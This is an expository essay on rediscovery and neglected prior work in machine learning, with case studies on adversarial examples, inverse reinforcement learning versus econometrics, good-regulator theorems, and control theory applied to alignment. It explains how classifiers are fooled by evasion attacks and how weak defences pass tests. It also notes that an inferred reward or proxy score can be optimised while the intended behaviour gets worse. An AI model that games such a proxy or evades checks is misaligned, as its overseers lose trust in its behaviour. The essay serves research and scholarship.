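Even if growth does not explain all of the fall, the rest may not be neglect, because some old work deserves to drop out of reference lists. Obsolescence is the decline in a work's use as it ages, and Traag lists several reasons for it. Later work may have replaced a result or shown it to be wrong, or the field may have abandoned the approach it belonged to. The idea may also have become common knowledge, which is absorption. A reader usually loses little by not knowing a paper whose result was replaced or disproved, or whose approach was abandoned, although an abandoned approach can return, as neural networks did.

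The phrase "fast-moving field" covers both growth and obsolescence. A field could double in size without making any earlier result obsolete, and a small field could discard most of its methods after one discovery. Nguyen and Eger describe both processes when they write that new knowledge arrives quickly in AI and old knowledge becomes outdated quickly. Their example of obsolescence is the software that scores machine-written text. Programs from the early 2000s dominated until much better ones overtook them in the late 2010s, so citing only the newer programs now may be sensible.

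*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* found that 62% of the citations in papers on reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, were to work less than two years old, compared with 47% in papers on evaluation metrics. It presents the recent references as further evidence that researchers are overlooking what people knew before large language models. It also takes them as a sign that research on reward models is moving quickly and that new results soon make benchmarks irrelevant. Both explanations may be true, but we can't tell from citation ages how much each contributes.

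Librarians faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did, because they had to decide which old journals to remove from the shelves. In 1970 Maurice Line distinguished real obsolescence from the apparent obsolescence caused by a literature's growth. In an example that Traag recounts, half of the citations to a literature go to work less than seven years old. If the literature grows by 5% a year, correcting for that growth raises the figure from seven years to almost 14. A librarian who ignored growth might therefore conclude too early that journals are losing their use.

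Ghaffari and Wilson trace much of the confusion to a mistake about conditional probability. The age of references shows how likely a cited paper is to be old, but whether old results are neglected depends on how likely an old paper is to be cited. Few cited papers may be old simply because old papers are a small part of the literature, even when authors are as willing to cite them as newer ones.

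They tested their uniform model on 30 articles from 2016 in each of four fields, and the mean ages were close to the predictions. In mathematics, for example, the mean was 5.19 years and the prediction was 5.40. But they counted only references to work from 2006 onwards, which limits the ages to a narrow range and makes agreement more likely. They also suggest testing the model on a fast-growing field that began in the last 20 years.

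### A study that could decide the question

A better test would start with a large sample of papers from, say, 1970 to 2000, covering machine learning and the neighbouring fields it might draw on. For each year since 2005, researchers would record whether any machine learning paper cited each one. They would then compare the result with the chance of a citation if references were chosen at random, using the actual number of papers and references in that year.

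Growth in the number of papers cannot by itself lower an old paper's yearly chance of being cited. A larger literature gives the paper more competitors, but it also brings more papers that could cite it. These effects cancel out if growth is steady and reference lists keep the same length, and the chance rises if growth speeds up. In the illustration where g jumps from 0.05 to 0.33, an average paper would receive about five times as many citations in 2022 as it did before 2013. A rise in this chance would not rule out neglect of old work, since Yin and Wang found that papers from 1970 received 7.87% more citations in 2013 than in 2006, and they attribute such rises to the growing supply of references.

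Whether a paper is cited at all is a better measure than its number of citations. Bollmann and Elliott found that the average NLP paper kept citing about the same number of old works while the number of papers grew, so total citations to old work must have increased. But those citations went to a shrinking set of works. A few famous papers could account for the whole increase while most of the others stopped being cited.

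The study would also have to separate obsolescence from neglect. Without seeing citation counts, specialists could judge whether each old paper's result still holds and whether it is relevant to a sample of recent papers. They would also check whether its main idea had passed into textbooks. Obsolescence or absorption would explain the lost citations if the only papers to lose them were outdated or had ideas that were already widely known, but if other papers that were still relevant had lost them too, the field would be neglecting useful work. The judgments would be partly subjective, so each paper would need several judges, including some from the older field.

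## Ways an old idea can go uncited, tested on adversarial examples

Citation counts can show that later authors did not cite an old paper, but not why. The reason matters for premise 4, that later authors missed the older results rather than absorbing them without citing them. An old idea can go uncited in at least five ways, and more than one can apply to the same idea.

| Kind | What happens | What would point to it |
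|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Authors use a familiar idea without naming its source | Textbooks contain the idea and colleagues recognise it |
| Simultaneous discovery | Separate groups reach the same result at about the same time | Drafts or letters show that the work overlapped |
| Later rediscovery | Someone reaches a published result without knowing of it | The authors say so when they learn of the earlier work |
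| Renaming | A known idea continues under a new term | The definitions match although the words differ |
| Knowing omission | Authors know the source and leave it out | They cite the same source elsewhere |

Only knowing omission can be dishonest, and even then the authors may just have run out of space.

### Absorption and multiple discovery

In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton wrote that when a field absorbs an idea and stops citing its source, the debt often only seems to go unacknowledged, because knowledgeable colleagues can still tell where the idea came from.

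Merton's own 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of social action is an example. Garfield (2004), in *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, found about 240 papers that cited the article, while a search for the term found at least 60,000. The larger figure overstates how widely his idea was absorbed, since "unintended consequences" is an ordinary English phrase and some of the papers may have cited one of Merton's books instead.

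Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, searched the full text of papers for hidden citations, which clearly credit a discovery without referencing the publication. For influential discoveries, these outnumber the citations that databases count. A missing reference to a famous older result is therefore weak evidence that the author had not heard of it. If the result is obscure, it is much less likely that the author left out the reference because the idea had become common knowledge.

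Absorption is also an explanation that flatters the neglected author. Merton suggested that researchers paid little attention to his early work on focus groups because they had absorbed it. Morgan (2021), in *Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups*, found that the citation record did not fit this explanation and looked more like that of a source that researchers had overlooked and later returned to. A claim of absorption therefore needs evidence that people were using the idea. One way to get it is to collect papers that name the idea and check whether they cite its source, as *Assessing Obliteration by Incorporation* (2012) did with 1,040 articles on "evolutionarily stable strategies", a concept associated with the biologist John Maynard Smith.

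Scientists also often make the same discovery independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that the history of science contains thousands of such cases, some almost simultaneous and others years apart. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 of them in 1922. The usual explanation is that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem. Merton named Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among the many people who had arrived at this explanation, and complained that people kept repeating it without developing it.

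Simultaneous discoverers are not at fault for failing to cite each other, and neither are some later rediscoverers. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists had to make them again. More often, the first discoverer published the result but nobody took it up. Merton compared such a result to a signal that gets lost in noise and has to be sent again.

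For that reason, he did not think repeated discoveries were always a waste. Duplication is probably wasteful when the problem is routine. But nobody knows how many people must work on a hard problem before one succeeds, and a result that several people find is more likely to be noticed.

### Delayed recognition and "Sleeping Beauties"

In 1980, Garfield used the term "delayed recognition" for papers that researchers ignore for years and then begin to cite heavily. In 2004, the citation researcher A. F. J. van Raan called such papers "Sleeping Beauties". Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, point out that van Raan did not cite Garfield's 1980 article.

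Researchers other than Garfield had cited his 1980 article only 10 times by the end of 2004. They cited it 20 times between 2007 and 2010. Of the 187 citations it received after van Raan's paper came out, 141 were in papers that also cited van Raan. Many researchers therefore probably found Garfield's article through the literature that van Raan's paper had started.

Mir and Ausloos attribute much of van Raan's success to his more vivid name for the idea. The place of publication may also have mattered. Garfield's article appeared in *Current Contents*, a magazine that he owned and edited, which had no peer review and which the main citation databases cover badly. Posts on the Alignment Forum have some of the same disadvantages. Van Raan's paper has only three references, so it is hard to tell from the omission whether he knew of Garfield's article.

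The new name also came with a new definition, so researchers using the two definitions may disagree about which papers qualify. By 1990, Garfield had set two criteria: a paper must have no more than 10 citations at age 10 and ten times as many at age 20, counting self-citations. Van Raan excluded self-citations and looked for a period with at most one or two citations a year, followed by four years with many more. Garfield's 1980 article meets van Raan's 2004 criteria but fails both of Garfield's. It had 21 citations by 1990, 16 of them from Garfield himself, and gained only four more in the next ten years.

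### A missing credit among citation researchers

In 1970, Price introduced the distinction between a reference, which a paper gives, and a citation, which a paper receives. The sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar drew the same distinction in 1974 without crediting Price at that point. A year later, Daryl Chubin and Soumyo Moitra wrote in a footnote that Price had introduced it and that Gilbert and Woolgar had then "reiterated" it.

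Simons (2026), in *Scaling In, Not Up?*, recounts Gilbert's 1977 analysis of this footnote. It looks like a routine acknowledgement at first, but a reader who knows that Gilbert and Woolgar had not credited Price could take "reiterated" as a mild reprimand. Gilbert used the footnote to argue that competent readers can disagree about the purpose of a reference, and did not claim to know what Chubin and Moitra had meant.

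Simons gave the same footnote to OpenAI's GPT-5. Given only the footnote, the model predicted in 29 of 30 runs that Gilbert and Woolgar would cite Price. Given the full texts, it produced 450 interpretations of the wording, more often as a statement about the idea's origins than as a reprimand. According to one interpretation, Gilbert and Woolgar do cite Price's 1970 paper in the same section, but mainly for Price's index. If that is right, they knew the paper and had not rediscovered its distinction. The texts don't show whether they thought the distinction too familiar to need a source, forgot where they had read it, or left out the credit on purpose.

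### Four questions about an alleged rediscovery

Because motives are hard to establish, the case studies in the following sections begin with four questions about what the documents show.

1. Can one statement be translated into the other? To find out, one replaces each term in the newer work with its counterpart in the older work and checks whether the claim still holds. If the assumptions differ, or if only a metaphor carries over, the two works are merely similar.
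2. Could the later authors have found the earlier work? It had to be public, and they needed a way to reach it, such as a shared vocabulary or a colleague who knew it. Garfield built the Science Citation Index partly to catch accidental duplication, and often found it by looking for papers that shared references. That method fails when two communities cite entirely different literatures.
3. What does the later work add? It may extend an old result to new conditions, or supply a proof or an experiment that the earlier authors lacked.
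4. What do its reference list and later acknowledgements show? A reference to the older work rules out ignorance of its existence. A later acknowledgement may reveal what the authors knew when they wrote.

Reference lists are imperfect evidence of where a paper's ideas came from. Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, argue that a citation should record which publication an author used, not who had the idea first. On that view, an author who learned an idea from a 2015 paper can properly cite that paper and omit the 1975 original. A cited work also may not have influenced the author much. In a survey that Bornmann and Leibel describe, authors reported that 54% of 17,154 citations in their own papers had little or no influence on their work.

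### From spam filters to image classifiers

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that fools a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate email. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in a paper posted in late 2013, after finding that deep networks could misclassify an image after changes too small for a person to see. Many papers on attacks and defences followed, and a growing number treated 2014 as the start of the subject.

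In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace adversarial machine learning to 2004 and call the later date usually given for its start a misconception. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes could get a spam email past a filter while leaving it readable. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues published a taxonomy of threats to learning systems that separated attacks on training data from attacks on the inputs to a finished model. Biggio and colleagues published work on attacks on a finished model's inputs in 2013, some months before Szegedy and colleagues posted theirs. Biggio and Roli conclude that research on deep networks had been "re-discovering well-known phenomena".

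The basic idea translates well. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, give the problem that Szegedy and colleagues set themselves. For an input x and a classifier f, the aim is to find the altered input x′ that solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖, subject to f(x′) = ŷ

where ŷ is a wrong label and ‖x′ − x‖ measures the size of the change. For an image, the size might be the number of altered pixels or the largest change to any one pixel. For an email, it could be the number of altered words, with the added condition that the message stays readable. In both cases, a small change moves the input across the classifier's boundary between two categories without changing what it means to a person.

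The match is not perfect, because a recipient can see the odd words in a spam email, while the altered photograph looks the same as the original. Serban and colleagues also note that the early taxonomy is broad enough to include adversarial examples but does not use the idea of a minimal change.

How much this difference matters depends on how "adversarial example" is defined. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term while co-writing the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, no longer thinks the change to the input has to be small. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a lecture text, he prefers to count any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. The spam emails of 2004 were adversarial examples by that definition, so the strongest argument that the 2013 finding was new relies on the narrower definition that Goodfellow has given up.

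Deep learning researchers could have found the security literature. NeurIPS, then called NIPS, hosted a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments in 2007, and the journal *Machine Learning* followed it with a special issue. But security researchers called an attack on a trained model "evasion", so a search for "adversarial examples" could miss their papers. At least one later paper also used the older terms "targeted" and "indiscriminate" with new meanings.

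Deep learning researchers also had little reason to look for earlier research. Goodfellow says that until about 2013, classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary inputs that most researchers saw nothing interesting in mistakes caused deliberately. This explains the neglect in deep learning better than the neglect in security. Biggio and Roli list 11 papers that implicitly date the field from 2014, and assign eight of them to computer security. Those eight come from the same discipline as the earlier research and still seem to overlook it, or at least to treat it as if it did not count.

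The 2013 work looks like a simultaneous discovery. Goodfellow agrees that Biggio and colleagues published first that year, but says the two projects ran at roughly the same time. His earliest written record of Szegedy's work is a 2012 email from the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. If the email describes the same finding, Szegedy cannot have taken it from the 2013 publication. Goodfellow is an interested party, as are Biggio and Roli, but nothing in their history contradicts the email. The email has no bearing on the spam research, which had been in print for years.

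Szegedy and colleagues added the finding that a network could recognise images well and still fail consistently after a change nobody could see. Few people would have predicted this from the spam results. The finding also widened the subject. According to Serban and colleagues, earlier researchers generally studied systems built for security, such as spam and virus detectors, while later researchers asked whether any application of machine learning was secure.

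Researchers disagree about who deserves credit for another finding. An input that fools one model often fools others, so keeping a model secret gives limited protection. Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues, while Biggio and Roli credit a paper from the security literature and say that others later showed the same effect for deep networks.

In their survey, Serban and colleagues agree with Biggio and Roli that recent papers on deep networks seem unaware of the earlier research. They date the term "adversarial examples" from about 2014 and the field from 2004. They also describe an earlier survey, by Liu and colleagues, that fitted adversarial examples into the original taxonomy of attacks. So by 2020 some surveys had reconnected adversarial examples to the earlier research. The complaints are about the later literature as a whole, however, and do not establish what Szegedy and colleagues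 had read.

The case is best described as a partial rediscovery under a new name, together with a simultaneous discovery in 2013 and a new result about imperceptible changes. Absorption fits poorly because researchers who had absorbed the security literature would presumably also have known its methods for testing defences, which many papers on deep networks neglected.

### Testing a defence against an informed opponent

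Before security researchers test a system, they write down a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Biggio and Roli divide the attacker's knowledge into the training data, the features the classifier uses, the learning algorithm and the trained model's parameters. A defence that works against an attacker who knows none of these may fail against one who knows them all. Serban and colleagues single out threat modelling as the part of the older research that papers on deep networks overlooked.

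Security researchers also learned from spam that attackers adapt. When filter designers blocked one trick, spammers switched to another. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend that designers imagine the next attack and try it on their own system before release.

Goodfellow makes a similar point in game-theoretic terms. If the attacker must commit to a method first, the defender can train the model on examples of it and will usually win. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the defence and respond, and no one has found a reliable way for the defender to win. Goodfellow adds that many papers never state which side moves first.

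A researcher can easily mistake a weak defence for a strong one. Some published defences appeared to work only because they hid information that one family of attacks relied on, and the models still made the same mistakes under other attacks. Goodfellow therefore warns that a model's measured accuracy under attack is usually an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs can also mislead, because the classifier that does best on them may do worst under attack. For this reason, security researchers had already proposed plotting a classifier's accuracy against attack strength. Goodfellow compares defences for image classifiers in a related way and also accounts for how often attacks happen. One defence lowered accuracy on ordinary images so much that it was worth using only if attackers supplied more than about 7% of the inputs.

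Most research on adversarial examples has used a simplified setting in which the attacker may make only a small change to a clean image. Goodfellow defends this setting as a tool for basic research but says it does not represent real security problems. The older literature began with the constraints of particular applications. For example, a spammer has to keep the message readable, and someone disguising malware has to keep it working.

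This case therefore gives Premise 5 some support. Knowing the older work would probably have led researchers to test defences more strictly from the start, because its advice about threat models and adaptive attackers applies to any classifier. It would not have given them a working defence, since the security researchers did not have one for deep networks either.

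## Inferring goals and regulating systems: control theory and econometrics

The spam researchers of 2004 and the image researchers of 2013 both studied classifiers. Control engineers and econometricians are further from machine learning, but since the 1960s they have worked on two questions that safety researchers now ask about AI: how to infer what an agent wants from what it does, and whether anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them.

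### Working backwards from behaviour

An engineer who designs a controller usually starts with an objective, such as keeping a rocket on course with little fuel, and works out the best way to act. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman reversed the problem in "When is a linear control system optimal?". He started with a rule for acting and looked for every objective that would make it the best one. Control theorists call this the inverse problem of optimal control. Kalman solved it for linear systems with one control and quadratic costs, which rise with the square of the deviation and of the effort.

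Suppose that x is a deviation from the desired state, and that it grows at a rate equal to its own size unless a controller pushes back with a force u:

dx/dt = x + u

The controller follows the rule u = −kx, which holds the system steady if k is greater than 1. Its cost at each moment is qx² + ru², where q is the weight on deviation and r is the weight on control effort. The rule is optimal only if q/r = k(k − 2). A controller with k = 3 is therefore optimal whenever q is three times r. A controller with k = 1.5 also holds the system steady, but it could be optimal only if q were negative, which would mean rewarding deviation. Kalman's method can therefore also show that a rule is not optimal for any objective of the assumed kind.

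Economists reached a similar problem through data about people. In 1987 John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace each bus's engine. Zurcher had to weigh the money wasted by replacing an engine early against the risk of a breakdown if he waited. Rust assumed that Zurcher balanced these costs as well as possible over the long run, and estimated them from his decisions. Such models are called dynamic discrete choice models because each decision affects later ones and the decision-maker picks from a short list of options.

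A perfect decision-maker should always do the same thing in the same situation, but real people do not. Rust's explanation was that Zurcher knew things the economist did not, such as an odd noise in one engine. This private information adds a random amount to the value of each option.

In machine learning, the problem is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone has to specify the reward, which is hard for a task like scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer a reward that would explain demonstrations of the task. The AI researcher Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

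Human demonstrators make mistakes, and their behaviour may not be the best under any simple reward. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) therefore gave each possible course of behaviour a probability. They required the model to match the demonstrators' averages on chosen features, such as the distance driven on motorways. From the distributions that matched, they chose the one with the highest entropy, or randomness, so that the model assumed as little as possible beyond the data.

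Safety researchers took up the idea because people's values are also hard to write down. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the problem of aligning an AI system's values with a person's as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not know at first what that reward is. (The section on reward models covers a related approach, which learns from people's judgments of which of two outputs is better.)

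### The shared choice rule

Rust's model and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning lead to the same formula. The probability that an agent in state s chooses action a is

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q(s, a) is the long-run value of the action, and σ sets how noisy the choices are. If σ is 1 and keeping an engine is worth one unit more than replacing it, the agent is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to keep it, which gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. Economists call the formula multinomial logit and machine learning researchers call it softmax, so this is also a case of renaming.

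The long-run value combines the immediate reward r with what the agent can expect afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = σ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The discount factor β is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of the future. V(s) is the value of being in state s, allowing for the noise in later choices.

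Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rule from both starting points. It follows from Rust's assumptions if the private information has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The entropy method gives exactly the same rule only in the version that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010. Their 2008 version counted randomness in the environment as well as in the agent's choices, which made the modelled agent too fond of risk. The two versions agree when each action has only one possible outcome, which is roughly true for a driver choosing roads.

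The fields explain the noise differently. In Rust's model, Zurcher always chooses his best option, and his choices look random only because the economist lacks some of his information. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives two equivalent readings of the entropy model. In one, the researcher picks the most random distribution that fits the data. In the other, the agent receives a bonus for being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust find the bonus hard to justify, because it is unclear why people would care how random their behaviour is.

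An advantage of the economists' explanation is that researchers can use it to tell when the formula should fail. The derivation assumes that the private information in one period is unrelated to the private information in the next. But an engine that makes an odd noise in March will probably still make it in April, so Zurcher's decisions may depend on information that persists from month to month. Econometricians have methods for handling this, but they require much more computation.

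Economists usually use their models to predict how people would respond to a change. One group estimated Danish drivers' preferences under a very high tax on new cars, then calculated what would happen if the government cut that tax and raised the one on petrol. Machine learning researchers mostly want a reward for training an agent, and they have applied their methods on a much larger scale. A model of route preferences for Google Maps had 360 million parameters and was trained on 110 million trips.

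### Different rewards, identical behaviour

Suppose an observer watches a robot that can be in a hall or a kitchen. At each step, the robot either stays where it is or walks through the door. It goes to the kitchen and stays there. The table gives two rewards that would explain this behavior when β = 0.9.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Walk from the hall to the kitchen | −1 | 8 |
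| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Walk from the kitchen to the hall | −1 | −11 |
| *In the hall, long-run advantage of walking* | *0.8* | *0.8* |
| *In the kitchen, long-run advantage of staying* | *3.8* | *3.8* |

Under reward A, the robot is rewarded for being in the kitchen and pays a small penalty for walking. Under reward B, it gets nothing for being there, but is rewarded for arriving and penalized for leaving. The long-run advantages are the same, so an ideal robot would behave identically under both. A robot that followed the softmax rule would also make each choice with the same probability under both rewards, so watching it for longer would not show which one it had.

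Suppose someone locks the door while the robot is in the hall. With reward A, the robot stays still, because pushing at the door takes effort and achieves nothing. With reward B, it pushes forever and collects 8 points for each push. An observer who inferred the wrong reward would have predicted the robot's behaviour perfectly until the door was locked.

Many other rewards would fit as well. One can take any function h of the state and define a new reward

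r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

The agent gains h, discounted, when it enters a state and loses h at the next step, so the additions cancel along any path except for a constant fixed by the starting state. Econometricians say the reward is not identified. In the example, h is 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall. If p changes, as when someone locks the door, the additions no longer cancel.

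In 1964, Kalman looked for every objective that fitted a rule, so his wording allowed for several answers. Rawat and Rust trace the econometric result to papers by Hotz and Miller in 1993 and by Rust in 1994. In machine learning, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell's 1998 paper with the observation. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published the formula for r′ as a way to change a reward without changing the best behaviour. The 2000 paper made non-identifiability a central issue. Machine learning researchers therefore knew of the problem within about five years of the econometricians, and nearly from the start of their own work on inverse reinforcement learning.

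### A citation in 1998 and a solution that arrived late

Russell's (1998) three-page abstract for a conference on learning theory, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, cited two works by economists: Thomas Sargent's 1978 article on estimating firms' demand for labour, and a 1994 manuscript by Rust titled "Do people behave according to Bellman's principle of optimality?". It cited neither Kalman's paper nor Rust's paper on bus engines, but anyone who followed the citation to Rust would have found the econometric literature.

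Nearly three decades later, Rawat and Rust described the two fields as having "independent origins". They did not cite Russell's 1998 paper, even though it cites Rust's own work. At least one history of the subject therefore omits this early link. The omission does not show that machine learning researchers had forgotten the econometrics in the meantime. The methods may also have developed independently, since the citation does not prove that Russell took anything from Rust.

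Rawat and Rust report one clear rediscovery. In 2024 Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues derived the softmax rule for inverse reinforcement learning from Gumbel-distributed private information, essentially as Rust had in 1987. Their title contains the economists' term "random utility", so they evidently knew some economics. They may have known the models of single choices that Rust extended, but not his extension.

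Premise 4, that later authors missed the older results, is therefore false for the founder of inverse reinforcement learning but true for at least one later paper. Premise 5, that the older results would have made a difference, depends on what econometricians did about non-identifiability. They usually set the reward of one action in every state by assumption, and call this action a normalising or anchor action. If an observer knew that the robot received a reward of −1 for walking through the door in either direction, the softmax probabilities would be enough to rule out reward B and every other alternative. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong anchor still fits past behaviour perfectly, but its predictions about new conditions can be wrong.

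Machine learning researchers developed their own remedies. Cao and colleagues proved that watching a softmax agent in two sufficiently different environments identifies its reward up to a constant. In 2018 Fu, Luo and Levine proposed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to separate the true reward from the h terms. When they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, a policy trained by an earlier method failed completely, but the robot learned to crawl when trained on the reward the new method had recovered.

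Fu and colleagues proved that this separation works only if every action has exactly one possible outcome and the reward does not depend on the action. These conditions rarely hold for people, who care how much effort or money their actions take. In 2026 Lee, Sudhir and Wang avoided the restriction by fixing the reward for one action, called an anchor action. They studied readers of serial fiction, who can always stop reading, and set the reward for stopping at zero. Econometricians had used anchor actions since at least the 1990s, so the technique already existed in 2018 and would probably have been useful then. But neither field can infer a reward from behaviour alone, so wider reading would not have solved the underlying problem.

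### Whether a good controller must contain a model

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of its environment. Planning uses the goal and the model to find the best behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out a third possibility, inferring the model from the behaviour and the goals, and use it to answer a question that cyberneticists raised in 1970.

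That year Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator observes the state of a system and chooses an action. The state and action together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning it has the lowest possible entropy. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest such regulator always responds to a given state with the same action. If it used two actions in the same state and they led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always using one of them. If they led to the same outcome, using both would be needlessly complex. Conant and Ashby called this map from states to actions a model of the system.

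The theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. Suppose a regulator has to keep the light in a room constant and can close a shutter that blocks all daylight. It can do this perfectly by keeping the shutter closed in all weather. This regulator is a fixed function of the weather, so under the theorem it counts as a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. Richens and colleagues make the same criticism and do not regard a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

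In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle, which uses a more demanding idea of a model. It applies to linear systems exposed to outside signals that follow a known pattern, such as a constant push or a steady oscillation. The controller must remove the lasting error that these signals cause, even after small changes in the system. Francis and Wonham proved that any such controller must use feedback from the error and contain a component that reproduces the dynamics of the outside signals.

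A car's cruise control is a simple example. On a long, even hill, the car needs a constant amount of extra throttle. A controller that sets the throttle in proportion to the speed error can supply this only while some error remains, so the car runs a little slow. Adding a component that accumulates past errors removes the shortfall, because it can hold a constant output after the error has gone. This component is the internal model. It models constant disturbances and contains no information about roads or engines.

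Richens and colleagues require the most from the agent and obtain the most complete model. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which the probabilities never change and every state is reachable from every other. The agent must be able to pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals. For each sequence, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, an outsider can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices with an error of at most

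√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof offers the agent a choice between two goals. The agent can aim for an event to happen at most r times in a series of trials, or for it to happen more than r times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. If the event has a probability of 0.3 and there are 100 trials, the agent should switch from one goal to the other when r is about 30, so the probability can be estimated from the switching point.

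If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for agents that can handle 51 sub-goals, and 0.03 for those that can handle 501. Relative to the probability being estimated, the bound is much weaker for rare events. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the estimate from an agent that can handle 501 sub-goals could be off by about 2 in 1,000, twice the true figure. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence and still contain almost no information about rare accidents.

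Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent pursuing only immediate goals need not have such a model. Their main theorem shows that a capable agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. In their experiment, they recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But these agents had learned explicit models and planned with them, so the experiment tested the recovery method, not whether models arise without being built in.

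The word "model" means something different in each of these three results, and none of the theorems translates into another. Richens and colleagues knew of the good regulator theorem, so their result is not a rediscovery. They criticised the theorem and proved something stronger under different assumptions. For the criticism, they refer readers to John Wentworth's 2021 Alignment Forum post, "Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem", so the forum helped bring an older result into a conference paper.

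They do not cite Francis and Wonham, though their references include a textbook on feedback control. The omission probably did little harm, because the internal model principle is about removing errors in linear systems and would not have supplied their proof. The principle is closer to a 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt, in which an agent that can adapt to many changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. In both results, a system needs a model because it has to cope with change. Researchers who study world models now also openly discuss their links with control theory. For example, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) relates world models to classical control and signal processing.

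### Perrier's case for formal control theory

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment researchers should make much more use of formal control theory. Many safety results come from testing particular models or trying to provoke harmful outputs from them, and they guarantee nothing about how those models behave under other conditions. Control engineers, by contrast, can often prove that a system will remain stable or never reach certain dangerous states. Perrier also wants researchers to specify which part of an AI system each safety measure acts on, and proposes a list of ten layers, from the physical hardware up to society.

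To show how such a proof might begin, Perrier gives a toy model with two equations:

w_{t+1} = w_t − u_t + ξ_t

y_t = cᵀw_t + v_t

Here w_t is the list of the model's parameters at step t of training, u_t is the change that the trainer makes, and ξ_t is random noise. The second equation describes the model's behaviour with one number, y_t, such as a toxicity score, which is a weighted sum of the parameters, with known weights c, plus measurement noise v_t. The trainer tries to keep y_t close to a target. Standard control theory gives the best way to do this for a linear system with a quadratic cost, the same kind of problem that Kalman inverted in 1964.

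Language models do not satisfy these assumptions. Their outputs depend on their parameters in a highly non-linear way, and nobody knows a set of weights c that would turn billions of parameters into a reliable toxicity score. The target is also a problem, because although a classifier can score toxicity, there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is honest or does what its user intended. If the score is a poor measure, a controller can hold it exactly on target while the behaviour people care about gets worse.

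Perrier anticipates the complaint that formal methods are infeasible, and replies that stochastic control is designed for noisy and uncertain systems. It can give bounds that hold with high probability when absolute guarantees are unavailable. This answers the part of the objection about randomness, but to calculate such a bound, an engineer still needs to know how the system responds to changes and how large the noise is. Robust control, which Perrier also suggests, tolerates errors in the engineer's model, but someone has to specify how large those errors could be, and nobody can yet do so with confidence for a language model in unfamiliar situations.

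The proposal is more convincing for the lower layers, such as supplying power and scheduling computing jobs, where engineers have accurate models and can measure what they want to control. Perrier acknowledges that the middle layers, which include training and the model's behaviour, are only partly observable.

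## Reward models and proxy goals: statistics, economics and text evaluation

Inferring a reward from demonstrations requires somebody who can demonstrate the task. People who could not write a good summary can often say which of two summaries is better. Chatbot developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that scores outputs. They then train the chatbot to produce outputs that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Statisticians have been turning comparisons into scores since the 1920s, and economists have long studied what goes wrong when employers pay people according to an imperfect score.

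### A formula from chess

Many reward models use a formula in which the probability that a person prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

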